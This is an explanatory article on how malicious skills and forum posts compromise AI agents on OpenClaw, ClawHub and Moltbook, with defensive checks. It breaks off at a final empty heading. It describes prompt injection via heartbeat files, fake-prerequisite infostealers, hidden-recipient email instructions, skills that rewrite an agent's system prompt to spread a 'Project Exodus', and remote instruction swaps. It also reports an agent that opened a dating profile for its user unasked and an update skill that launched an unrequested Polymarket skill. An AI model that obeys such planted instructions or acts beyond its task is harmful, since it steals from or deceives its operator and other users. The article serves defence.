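# Malicious code and API-key theft among AI agents on shared platforms: how the attacks work and how a community of agents can defend itself

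## Agents, skills, keys and shared platforms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands, reading files and posting messages. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. An agent can do little without API keys, which are secret strings that let anyone who holds them use a service in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. One key gives access to the language model, and others may give access to a mailbox, a code repository or a cloud account.

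Many agents also install skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent uses to learn a task. The skills come from a registry, a public collection that accepts uploads from nearly anyone. Some agents also read and answer posts on forums where other agents write. Since January 2026, attackers have used both registries and forums to plant malicious code on operators' machines and steal their API keys. Much of the evidence comes from the agent program OpenClaw, its registry ClawHub, and the forum Moltbook.

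### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that runs on the operator's own computer or server and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It became Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenClaw three days later. The old names still appear in file paths and settings, so a search of a machine for traces of an agent should include them all. In February, Steinberger announced he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026.

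ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw skills. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) noted that most users find their skills there. Researchers published findings on several campaigns of malicious skills that month. ClawHub responded by screening uploads with VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan, and its skill pages now show the results before installation. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked.

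Moltbook resembles Reddit, with topical communities, comments and votes, except that only agents are supposed to post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought it in March. By then it had already had one serious security failure, a database open to outsiders.

On 1 October 2026, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, were linked to a verified human. Neither number counts active users. Exame's *Moltbook* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine of 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments, gives a better idea of who writes there. The ten busiest accounts produced 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, up from 6% in the weeks when the forum first went viral. One account averaged 410 posts a day. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post per half hour. Exame could not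 establish whether they were exempt. Moltbook lists more than 33,000 communities, but 80% of the recent posts were in one of them, "general".

The sample covers only public content at four fixed times of day, so the exact shares may be off. The concentration still matters for security because, if agents read posts roughly in proportion to how much each account posts, most of what a newcomer reads comes from a handful of accounts. An attacker would then gain more from controlling one of those accounts than from controlling thousands of quiet ones.

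### One agent's day

This example uses OpenClaw's default settings as its developers documented them between May and July 2026. A run begins when the operator sends the agent a first message in the morning. According to OpenClaw's *Skills* page, the software first works out which skills the agent may use. It then loads those skills' API keys into the environment, a set of variables that programs started during the run normally inherit. It also adds each skill's name and description to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any message. When the run ends, the software restores the old environment.

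Other secrets stay on disk permanently. OpenClaw's security documentation lists where they are stored. The credentials for the model provider, for example, are in a file named auth-profiles.json, inside a hidden folder in the operator's home directory. The agent's session transcripts are in the same folder tree, and any program with access to the file system can read them.

Later in the morning the operator wants the agent to handle a new kind of task and installs a skill from ClawHub with one command. The skill's main file, SKILL.md, has a short header with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, so what follows applies well beyond OpenClaw.

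*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the loading of a skill into three stages. At startup, the model sees only each skill's name and description. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md. If the instructions refer to other files or scripts, the agent fetches or runs them as needed. When it runs a bundled script, only the script's output enters the model's context window (the text the model can take into account at one time), not the source code. An agent can therefore read SKILL.md carefully and still not know what the script did.

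By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. Its developers describe this as an intended convenience for a single trusted operator. The operator has to switch on the sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Version 2.0 kept that default.

In the afternoon, the operator decides the agent should join Moltbook and sends it a link to a file on the forum's website. An early version of the file, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, contained commands to download a skill and several companion files into the agent's skills folder, and commands for registering, reading and posting. When the agent registers, it receives an API key for the forum and a link for the operator, who claims the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. A copy of the instructions on Playbooks, a directory of skills, recommends saving the key as plain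 text in a file called credentials.json.

Another copy, uploaded to ClawHub, includes a warning in capitals never to send the key to any domain but Moltbook's own. ClawHub flagged that copy as suspicious. Whatever the reason, the case shows why it is hard to judge skills from an outline of what they do, because a skill that downloads files from the web, writes them into the skills folder and handles a secret looks much the same whether or not its author is honest.

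From then on the agent visits the forum without further instructions. OpenClaw has a timed check-in called the heartbeat, which by default starts a new turn every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page, the model receives a prompt each time to read the file HEARTBEAT.md, if it exists, and "follow it strictly". Moltbook's documentation recommends a visit every half hour to check notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote. Joining the forum thus amounts to adding an instruction to the heartbeat list to fetch the latest posts and respond to them.

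At the default interval, the heartbeat runs 48 times a day. Each run takes place in the agent's main session, with the earlier conversation in its context. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send the outcome to any messaging channel, and the control panel hides heartbeat prompts and routine acknowledgements. An operator who wants to know what the agent read overnight has to open the transcripts.

### Why the arrangement is dangerous

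Nothing that happened that day required a mistake by the operator. The problem is that a language model receives the operator's request, a skill's instructions and a stranger's post in one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it and may mistake it for an instruction. Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where programmers solved a similar problem by sending the query and the user's data through separate channels, so that the database can't mistake data for part of a query. Skills have no second channel. OpenClaw labels outside text before passing it to the model, but the label is part of the same stream, and OpenClaw's developers write that prompt injection "is not solved". They add that an attack is possible even if strangers can't message the agent, because the injected text can be in a web page, email or attachment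 that the agent opens for its own operator.

An instruction from a stranger would matter less if the agent could do little, but a skill can use everything the agent has. Li and colleagues describe this with two sets. *A* contains all the actions open to the agent, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs. *D*, a subset of *A*, contains the actions that a skill declares in its header and description. The operator approves the skill after looking at *D*, but the approval grants all of *A*, including the actions the skill didn't declare. The approval applies in every later session and remains in force if someone later changes the skill's contents.

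Earlier designs were stricter. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered until April 2024, ran on the provider's servers, could perform only declared operations, and had to go through review. They were also harder to write, could not express long procedures, and had few users, so the looser format won partly on merit. How far *A* extends still depends on the software that runs the skill. On Anthropic's hosted service, a SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the same file runs with the user's full local privileges unless the user turns on isolation. VirusTotal said a bad skill in OpenClaw without a sandbox can reach "basically your entire system".

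An attacker who copies an agent's API key gains the access it grants, because the service checks the key but cannot identify who sent it. The agent's own copy still works, so its operator may notice nothing until a bill arrives. A stolen key for a model provider lets the thief run models at the owner's expense. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) explains that a thief with an agent's Moltbook key can edit or delete the agent's posts and publish malicious instructions under its name, to readers who may have learned to trust it.

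Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, broadens the three to authority, exposure and action, because an agent under someone else's direction can do harm without leaking anything, such as by deleting files or spending money. The agent in the example had all three by the end of its first afternoon on the forum.

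### Who is attacking

Behind a malicious skill or post there may be a person, an agent, or both, and the cases call for different responses.

In the simplest case, a person writes a malicious skill for agents, uploads it under an appealing name and waits, as in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub in early 2026. The attacker doesn't need an agent to do this. The method scales well because victims install the malware themselves. Li and colleagues report a campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. It collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines and build servers.

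A person can also direct an agent to attack others. Such an agent can post, reply and change its approach all day, which older influence operations needed paid staff or clumsy scripts to do. Tran notes that researchers attributed most of the prompt injection they observed on Moltbook to a single actor. This shows how much one party can produce, but that actor could have used a simple script rather than an agent.

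An honest agent can also become a threat because of something it reads. Irregular describes how this could happen through the heartbeat. The agent fetches a malicious post, mistakes it for an instruction, and copies a line of it into HEARTBEAT.md, a file it can edit. The line remains even if the post is deleted, and at the next check-in the agent reads it as part of its operator's own list, with nothing to mark where it came from. Irregular presents this as an analysis of the design and reports no observed case, but each step uses a documented feature. An attacker who succeeds this way can use whatever the agent could already reach, such as mail, calendars and files. The agent is then a danger to others on the forum, and its operator does not yet know it has been compromised.

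Finally, an agent may exceed its task with no outsider involved. In February 2026 the computer science student Jack Luo discovered that his OpenClaw agent had opened a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating platform, and was screening possible partners. He had told it to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents. The harm was mostly embarrassment. An agent that finds someone else's API key and uses it because its task needs one would be acting in the same way, but the harm would fall on the key's owner.

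Readers can seldom tell from a post which of these four produced it, because Moltbook receives only a title, a text, the name of a community and a valid key, and any of the four can send those. In the forum's first week, a journalist posted by hand using commands copied from an agent's instructions. Moltbook has since added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people, but a person can have a model solve it and then post whatever they like. The link to a verified human shows who claimed the account, but this helps little if someone has since stolen the key or hijacked the agent.

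Behaviour over time provides more evidence, but mostly about whether activity is automated or manual. The magazine Exame treats activity at near-perfect three-minute intervals as strong evidence of automatic scheduling, but not as evidence of who chose the subject. It also found 651 comments that appeared to contain leaked drafts or instructions, some beginning with a note that the user wanted a short and sincere comment. Those notes show how the text was produced but don't identify who gave the instructions.

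Uploads are also hard to attribute. Li and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker can publish under any identity, since no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. They also assume that an attacker who takes over an honest author's account can reach everyone who already installed that author's skills. An agent that can run commands can also run the publishing command.

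A defender therefore has to judge a post by what it asks for and a skill by what it does, and can usually do so without knowing who is behind either. Who was responsible matters after the harm is done, because the right response depends on it. Banning the account may be enough to stop a publisher of malware, at least until the publisher opens another. A hijacked agent will keep attacking on instructions in its own heartbeat file until its operator cleans the file and replaces the keys. An agent that overstepped on its own will probably do so again if its permissions stay the same.

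## Checking a skill before installing it

An operator can stop a malicious skill most easily before installing it, because approving a skill gives it access to everything the agent can reach. The best-documented example of the attacks a check has to catch is ClawHavoc, a campaign that put large numbers of malicious skills on ClawHub in January and February 2026. Koi Security (2026), which examines software marketplaces for malware, discovered and named the campaign.

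### ClawHavoc step by step

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January and mass uploads began four days later, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. The attackers chose names that people would search for or mistype. Koi Security counted 29 skills whose names were misspellings of ClawHub, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", along with 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 supposed software updaters. Many were copies of one another with a few random characters added to the name.

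The descriptions looked professional. Some ran to 500 or 700 lines and explained features, settings and typical uses. Antiy suspects the attackers generated them with AI.

The description contained a fake prerequisite, a setup step that tells the user or agent to install something that is actually malware. In most ClawHavoc skills, it was a helper program called "openclaw-agent" that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive from GitHub. Mac users had to open a page on a text-sharing site, copy a command and paste it into the terminal. Antiy argues that this worked well on technically skilled people, who are used to installing extra components before an AI tool will run. An agent with permission to run commands may carry out the step itself.

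The pasted command contained an encoded string, which the computer decoded and ran to fetch a script from the attackers' server. The script then downloaded a program and started it. The terminal displayed an official-looking web address that the command never contacted. Because the malware was downloaded separately, the skill's own folder contained only instructions to install something. The attackers could also change what the text-sharing page delivered without changing the published skill.

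The final program was an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and wallet data and sends them to an attacker. Koi Security identified the Mac version as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can buy on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) called it a probable new strain of a different family, NovaStealer. These are probably two names for the same malware. Antiy decrypted its sample's configuration and also concluded that it was Atomic, and that sample is exactly the same size as the file OpenSourceMalware examined, 521,440 bytes.

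According to Koi Security, this infostealer takes Mac keychain passwords, browser data, more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram sessions, server login keys, terminal command history, and files from the desktop and documents folders. OpenSourceMalware reports that the infostealer also takes cloud credentials and .env files, where many programs, including agents, keep API keys. The Windows program could also record keystrokes.

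These lists come from analysing the malware, so they describe what it could collect. None of the reports counts victims or estimates the losses. OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to a single account, and Antiy found 14,285 downloads of 60 skills from another account. Neither number measures infections, because a victim still had to carry out the fake prerequisite after downloading the skill, and an attacker can inflate a download count.

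Removing the skill does not remove the infostealer, which is a separate program. Unit 42 reports that some of the fake updaters also set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers after the user deleted the skill.

### Why the published counts differ

Several parties counted malicious skills in early February and reached very different totals. Koi Security audited the whole registry, and Antiy searched the registry's history. The researcher Paul McCarty traced the uploads of seven accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* credits him with OpenSourceMalware's report. BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning* reported that the security company SlowMist used its own threat-monitoring system. Unit 42 cites another estimate, from the security company Bitdefender.

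| Who counted | What they examined | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 1 February | 341 malicious, 335 of them from ClawHavoc |
| McCarty, for OpenSourceMalware | Uploads by seven accounts | 1–3 February | 386 malicious |
| Antiy | ClawHub's upload history, including removed skills | 5 February | 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts |
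| SlowMist, via BitDegree | Entries flagged by its monitoring system | 9 February | 472 high-risk entries |
| Bitdefender, via Unit 42 | A sample from the platform's first weeks | Early February | About 17% malicious |
| Koi Security, update | A registry of more than 10,700 skills | 16 February | 824 malicious |

Antiy's total is the highest mainly because it includes more uploads by the same few people. It exceeds McCarty's by 798. Of these, 323 are more packages from hightower6eu, the most prolific account in both lists, and 450 come from two accounts that McCarty did not list. Antiy also counted packages that ClawHub had already taken down, so dividing its total of 1,184 by the 3,498 skills online when it published would wrongly suggest that a third of the registry was malicious.

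McCarty's count grew while he was investigating. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* cited a figure of at least 14 from an early version of his report. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. SlowMist's "high-risk" is a weaker label than "malicious", and Bitdefender's percentage cannot be converted to a count without its sample size.

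An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found far fewer, with 49 likely malicious skills out of 2,556 (1.9%). Its standard was a general list of security risks in language-model applications. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since a copy of the registry made just before 31 January would have missed almost all of ClawHavoc.

For someone choosing a skill, Koi Security's first audit is the most useful because it covered every skill available on one day, and about one in eight was malicious. Two weeks later the share was below 8%, even if all 824 malicious skills were still online.

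### Scripts and written instructions

ClawHavoc depended on text that led to a program, but a skill can also do harm with just text or just a program. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks in code, attacks in written instructions, and attacks that use both.

A code attack puts malicious code in a skill's scripts or commands. Koi Security found two skills for the betting site Polymarket whose search function worked as advertised. But one line, around line 180 among hundreds of lines of ordinary code, gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search.

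An instruction attack needs no malicious code, because the agent does the damage with its normal tools. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that told the agent to add a hidden recipient to outgoing messages without asking or telling the user. A program that checked only the skill's scripts would have found nothing wrong.

In a mixed attack, the instructions have the agent prepare a file, which a script then uses to do harm. Each part can look innocent when read separately.

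A check that reads only a skill's code will miss a lot of ordinary malware, as well as attempts to manipulate the agent. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in the malicious skills they studied and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md. Only 33.1% of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the agent or extract its context. Most of the others were things like commands to download and run a program, written into the documentation.

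### What two larger studies found

Liu and colleagues wanted a set of skills they had confirmed as malicious by watching them run. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading API keys or running downloaded code, and also used a language model to examine the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.

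Harmless skills, such as password managers that have to read passwords, can also match a suspicious pattern. The team therefore ran every candidate in an isolated container holding fake keys and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. They ran each skill several times with different requests, for up to 60 seconds each time. Of the candidates, 762 behaved suspiciously, for example by sending a fake key to an outside address. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed a skill only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. The two sites later removed all of them.

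The 0.16% is a minimum. The researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. If that share holds for all 4,130, about 3,850 skills contained code or instructions that the team did not observe running. The study does not establish how many of those were malicious, so the true number of malicious skills could be close to 157 or many times higher.

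One publisher produced 85 of the 157 confirmed cases, each imitating a different brand. All 85 contained the same reassurance that the user's credentials were never transmitted and a command that downloaded and ran outside code.

Guo and colleagues built a larger collection to test detection tools. It includes 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub, some recovered from the registry's version history after removal. Two researchers checked each one by hand. Of the 703, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite as the delivery method, and two accounts had published 81%.

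These percentages describe already known campaigns. The team started from public reports of malicious skills, then looked for more from the same accounts and on similar topics. A quiet attacker with one well-made skill would be hard to find this way. The percentages are still strong evidence that a single rule, refusing programs from outside the skill, would have stopped most of the attacks known so far.

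Twelve of the 703 skills attacked the agent itself. Two, "moltbookagent" and "publish-dist", included a script to rewrite the agent's system prompt so that its purpose became serving someone called "Mi$tA" and advancing "Project Exodus". The new prompt also instructed the agent to collect other agents' system prompts and spread the project to them. Another skill instructed the agent to give one fixed reply and explain nothing. A fourth, "project-init", added a command to Claude Code's settings that would make the agent fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

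An antivirus program has little to detect when a skill rewrites an agent's purpose. But the consequences for the operator can be worse than a stolen password, because the agent keeps working with its owner's permissions while pursuing someone else's goal.

### Fraud without malware

Two of the five skills that Unit 42 found unblocked on ClawHub made money for their publishers without stealing a key or infecting a machine. One of them, "Money-radar", offered financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product had a link that earned the publisher a commission, and the instructions in SKILL.md required the agent to always use those links. Users saw advertising presented as the agent's own judgement, and the publisher could change the list at any time.

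The skill "Letssendit" recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Its instructions led them to pool money in the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at the lowest price, distribute some to the agents, and then launch it publicly. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, while the operator sold at a profit. Unit 42 inferred this from the skill's design and gives no figure for losses.

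Both skills did roughly what their instructions described, so searching for hidden code would not have exposed either one. If a skill moves money, recommends purchases or decides which sellers the user sees, the reader has to ask who profits when the agent follows the instructions, even if the code is clean.

### The pre-installation procedure

A clean result on the registry's page does not replace this procedure. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes a skill with a remote-control backdoor that had passed ClawHub's official checks, and Unit 42 found that a skill that delivered an infostealer had passed them too. "Security scanner" skills from the same registry are also unreliable, since Koi Security found fake ones among the malicious uploads. The checks below start with the quickest, and an operator can stop as soon as one gives a reason to refuse the skill.

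An agent can **confirm the publisher** by starting from the website of the product the skill is supposed to work with and following its link to the skill, if there is one, instead of searching the registry by name. It can then compare the account name letter by letter and check the account's age and other uploads. In early February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, so having an account was little evidence that a publisher was trustworthy.

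Checking the publisher's account catches misspelt names and mass publishers. An account with 28 copies of one updater, or with supposedly official skills for 85 unrelated brands, is enough reason to stop. The check misses a new attacker who has uploaded one plausible skill, and it fails completely if someone has taken over an honest publisher's account. It also counts against honest newcomers, so a new account alone is a reason to examine the skill more carefully rather than to reject it.

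A reviewer should download the skill without installing it and read every file as plain text, including scripts, settings and supporting documents. A formatted page can hide comments and invisible characters that the agent will still read. The agent that holds the keys shouldn't do this review, because the files may contain instructions aimed at it. A language model without tools or keys can help explain a script, but the files can mislead it too.

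OpenSourceMalware found many of the early payloads in plain view in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, so even a quick reading would have caught them. Careful reading also finds attacks in the middle of working code and in settings files. If the skill is a version of an existing one, comparing the two line by line is better than reading only the new one. Liu and colleagues found a near-copy of a presentation skill in which three added lines told the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files. Few people would notice three lines among almost 500, but comparison software shows them immediately.

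An operator who reads a skill before installing it can't see what it will fetch later, such as remote instructions that the publisher can change after installation. How much the operator catches also depends on their patience and knowledge. A skill has not passed the check if the operator can't understand it or can't read all of it, including any oversized files. One skill that Unit 42 examined had a README file padded with 22 MB of filler, and there is no legitimate reason for a skill to include a text file that large.

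**An agent can compare what a skill asks for with its purpose.** It can list every file the skill reads, every address it contacts, every command it runs and every key it needs, then check whether the advertised task would fail without each one. Liu and colleagues consider comparing documentation with behaviour the most productive way to detect malicious skills. Of their 157 confirmed cases, 115 had functions that a user could not have inferred from the public description, most often connections to undisclosed addresses.

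The other 42 had no such hidden functions, so a skill can match its description and still be malicious. The comparison is weakest when the advertised purpose justifies dangerous access. A trading bot needs an exchange key and an email assistant needs the mailbox, so either is a good disguise for a malicious skill. In such cases the operator should also ask where the data goes after the skill uses it and who earns money from the result.

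If SKILL.md requires another program, the reader should not follow its link or paste its command, but should check independently that the program exists and get it from its maker or the operating system's usual package source. The reader should refuse the skill outright if the setup involves a password-protected archive, an encoded string passed to the terminal, a download from a bare IP address, a command copied from a text-sharing site, or a step that removes the system's warning about downloaded files. Urgent language about a "critical requirement" is a reason for more suspicion. The agent needs the same rules, because otherwise it may complete the setup before anyone has looked at it.

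In the sample that Guo and colleagues collected, 607 of the 703 skills used a fake prerequisite, which suggests that this check is the most valuable of the five. Attackers kept using the method after the publicity. Unit 42 found two skills, uploaded on 17 May 2026, that had nearly the same wording and the same kind of text-sharing page as ClawHavoc but used a new server and a different infostealer. A ban on the method would have caught both skills, even though a list of known bad addresses would have missed the new server.

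The rule doesn't protect against malicious code already inside the skill, or against instructions that use only the agent's normal tools. It also excludes some legitimate skills whose authors distribute their helper programs carelessly. This loss is acceptable because the operator can't tell them from malware by looking at the setup page.

Before installing a skill, you can test it on a spare or virtual machine that holds no personal files and isn't logged in to any real account, with fake keys where the agent would normally keep real ones. Canary credentials, which are fake keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them, are best because they can also reveal a theft that the network log missed. The test setup should record every attempted connection and block any that the test doesn't need. Even a blocked attempt is informative, since a calendar skill, for example, has no reason to contact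 an unknown server. The test should include several ordinary tasks, followed by a check for changes to any settings or the agent's own instructions.

A test run catches behaviour that a reader of the code overlooked or its author disguised. It misses code that activates only on a certain date, after a certain phrase or on a particular kind of computer. Liu and colleagues' sample contained triggers that did not fire during testing, which suggests that this gap is large, although their runs lasted about a minute each and an operator can run a test for days.

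Instruction attacks are also less predictable than malicious code. Guo and colleagues generated test skills of each kind and ran them with a real agent. They confirmed 94.5% of the code attacks but only 75.8% of the instruction attacks, even though they counted cases in which the agent recognised the attack and refused. If nothing harmful happens in a test, the model may just have ignored the instruction that time. Another model, or the same one on a different task, might follow it.

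### An invented weather skill

Suppose an operator finds a skill called "city-weather", described as giving a forecast for any city. The folder contains SKILL.md and one short script. The account that published it is two months old and has no other uploads, so checking the publisher doesn't show whether the skill is safe.

Further down, SKILL.md tells the agent to read the file that holds all its API keys "to check the configuration" and to pass the contents to the script. The script requests the forecast, then sends "usage statistics" to a second address, along with whatever the agent passed to the script. The operator writes down each request and compares it with the skill's purpose.

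| What the skill asks for | Does a forecast need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a city | Yes | Accept |
| A connection to the weather service named in the description | Yes | Accept after checking the address |
| A key for that weather service | Sometimes | Create a new key for this service only |
| The file with all the agent's keys | No | Refuse |
| A connection to a second address for "usage statistics" | No | Refuse |

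This is a mixed attack. The script never opens the key file, so read alone it looks like a program that sends some statistics, and SKILL.md read alone seems to contain an odd but perhaps innocent configuration check. The operator can see the theft by tracing the key file's contents from SKILL.md to the script.

The rule against outside installers doesn't help, because the skill installs nothing. A test with fake keys would probably expose it, since one of the keys would appear in the data sent to the second address. But if the script sent its statistics only on Mondays, a test on a Tuesday would find nothing, while the written comparison would still work.

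A forecast requires a city and perhaps one key, so the operator should not install a weather skill that asks for every key the agent has. The author may only have been careless, although a real weather skill on ClawHub did steal its users' key file. The operator doesn't need to know the author's intent to reject the skill.

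## Watching an installed skill for changes

Suppose the operator finds another weather skill, and this one passes every check. The review covered the skill's files and the pages they linked to only as they were that day, but the operator's approval stays in force when the skill changes.

An installed skill changes most obviously when an update replaces its files. Some skills exist only to update others, and these need particular care. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a sandbox test of an OpenClaw skill called "update". When asked to check whether the installed skills were out of date, the agent fetched files from unverified servers, tried to install Python packages system-wide, and started a Polymarket skill that nobody had mentioned. The sandbox's limits on administrator rights stopped the packages from being installed.

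A skill that fetches remote instructions from a web address each time it runs can also change its behaviour while its files stay the same. Li and colleagues call such a skill "a pointer rather than a specification". And a skill, or an address it depends on, can pass to a new owner.

### The June 2026 demonstration

*The Story of Skills*, a report by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security company AIR, published on 22 June 2026, showed how remote instructions get past a review. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked AIR's account against the skill's file and its GitHub history.

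The skill, "brand-landingpage", interviewed users about their brand and then built a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which are users' public bookmarks. It was accepted after a few days, so it appeared with the whole collection's stars. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

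The skill's files contained no malicious code. Its setup section told the agent to treat a documentation page as the ground truth, install any missing Stitch software, and spare the user the technical details. As Hoppe points out, an honest author might write all of this for a new product. The only problem was the page's address, which contained the product's name but belonged to AIR, not Google. At first the address led to the genuine documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.

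Independent records support AIR's claim that scanners passed the skill. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a scan result on the cloud company Vercel's skill registry, skills.sh, rated the skill safe on 23 April and described AIR's domain as the vendor's own. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated it safe again on 2 May. Three weeks before AIR published, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed several scanners with its own malicious skills (*The sorry state of skill distribution*, 2026).

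One scanner did better on a nearly identical skill. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) records a "suspicious" verdict from 19 April, partly because the agent might install software from a source that the skill's registry entry didn't specify. There is no evidence that AIR uploaded that copy, and The Hacker News doesn't list ClawHub among the scanners in AIR's test. Still, the verdict shows that a reviewer can object to an unexplained installation without knowing what the linked page will later contain.

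### What the figure of 26,000 agents means

AIR's figure of more than 26,000 agents comes from this experiment. *Partnering with Air*, by Sequoia Capital, one of AIR's investors, attributes it to *The Story of Skills* and gives a different figure for a later study. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, so reports that AIR compromised or controlled these agents need qualifying. Still, any agent that ran the script ran a stranger's code with its operator's permissions, and a criminal could have taken much more. AIR's claim that it could have seized full control of every agent is unconfirmed.

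The number is also uncertain. The Hacker News reports that AIR counted agents by the email addresses they sent back, and warns that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. The number could instead have come from public install counters. Claude Marketplaces' directory page, *brand-landingpage*, showed 25,400 installs on 17 May, and the registry's own page, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), showed 27,500 on 7 July.

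AIR's figure of 26,000 agents is therefore very close to the number of installs. For that many agents to have returned an address, almost everyone who installed the skill would have had to use it after AIR changed the page, unless the counters missed many installs. It is safer to read 26,000 as a rough count of installs and treat the number of agents that ran the script as unknown.

The skill's file was still on GitHub when Hoppe wrote on 23 September. Whoever owns the linked domain controls what an agent reads there, so if AIR's registration lapsed, a criminal could buy the domain and take over the attack.

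### When an address or account changes hands

AIR later looked for skills already exposed in this way and, according to Sequoia Capital, found 925 live skills that drew prompts or software from dead links. AIR registered the addresses and, by the same account, took control of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. This figure, too, seems to count installs rather than agents that obeyed a new instruction. The method works even on an honest author's skill if the author stops paying for a domain.

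An attacker can also take control of a popular skill, and SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* lists account takeover and claiming abandoned repositories as ways to do this. A new maintainer is therefore a reason to review a skill again before accepting the next update, even if the name and download page look the same.

### Zenity's cloned skills

Criminals used the same delay in the July 2026 campaign that Li and colleagues reported. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity, the security company that uncovered the campaign, shows how clean copies became malicious.

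On 2 July an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. Three days later the copied skills were on skills.sh, identical to the originals, and already had installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places. The guide told the agent to download and run a program that stole credentials. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program searched 127 locations, including the settings of AI coding tools.

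The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The agent opened the setup guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip, so testing the skills on some other task would probably have revealed nothing. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity but 22 days after the setup guide appeared.

The reported 1.7 million installations are the sum of the copied skills' install counters. Zenity says that these counters don't measure unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Its figures also suggest that the total counted many installations repeatedly. On 11 July, six skills had 46,600 installs in total, almost exactly six times the leading skill's 7,800, so all six counters must have been nearly equal. Several later reached about 300,000. The counters would match like this if most users installed the whole set at once,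 in which case 1.7 million would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set. One user or automated build server can account for many of those.

As with the ClawHavoc downloads, an installation doesn't prove a theft. People who installed the skills before 11 July received clean files, and kept them unless they updated. Even after that date, an agent had to follow the setup guide or run the attacker's copy of Paperclip for a theft to occur. The install count also excludes people who copied the instructions from elsewhere. It is good evidence that the skills were widely distributed, but it is not a count of victims or a reliable upper limit on their number.

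Removing a skill from the registry doesn't delete it from users' machines, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes. Zenity advises operators to treat both the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran. If they can't rule out that it ran, Zenity advises them to replace any credentials it could have reached.

### A skill designed to overwrite itself

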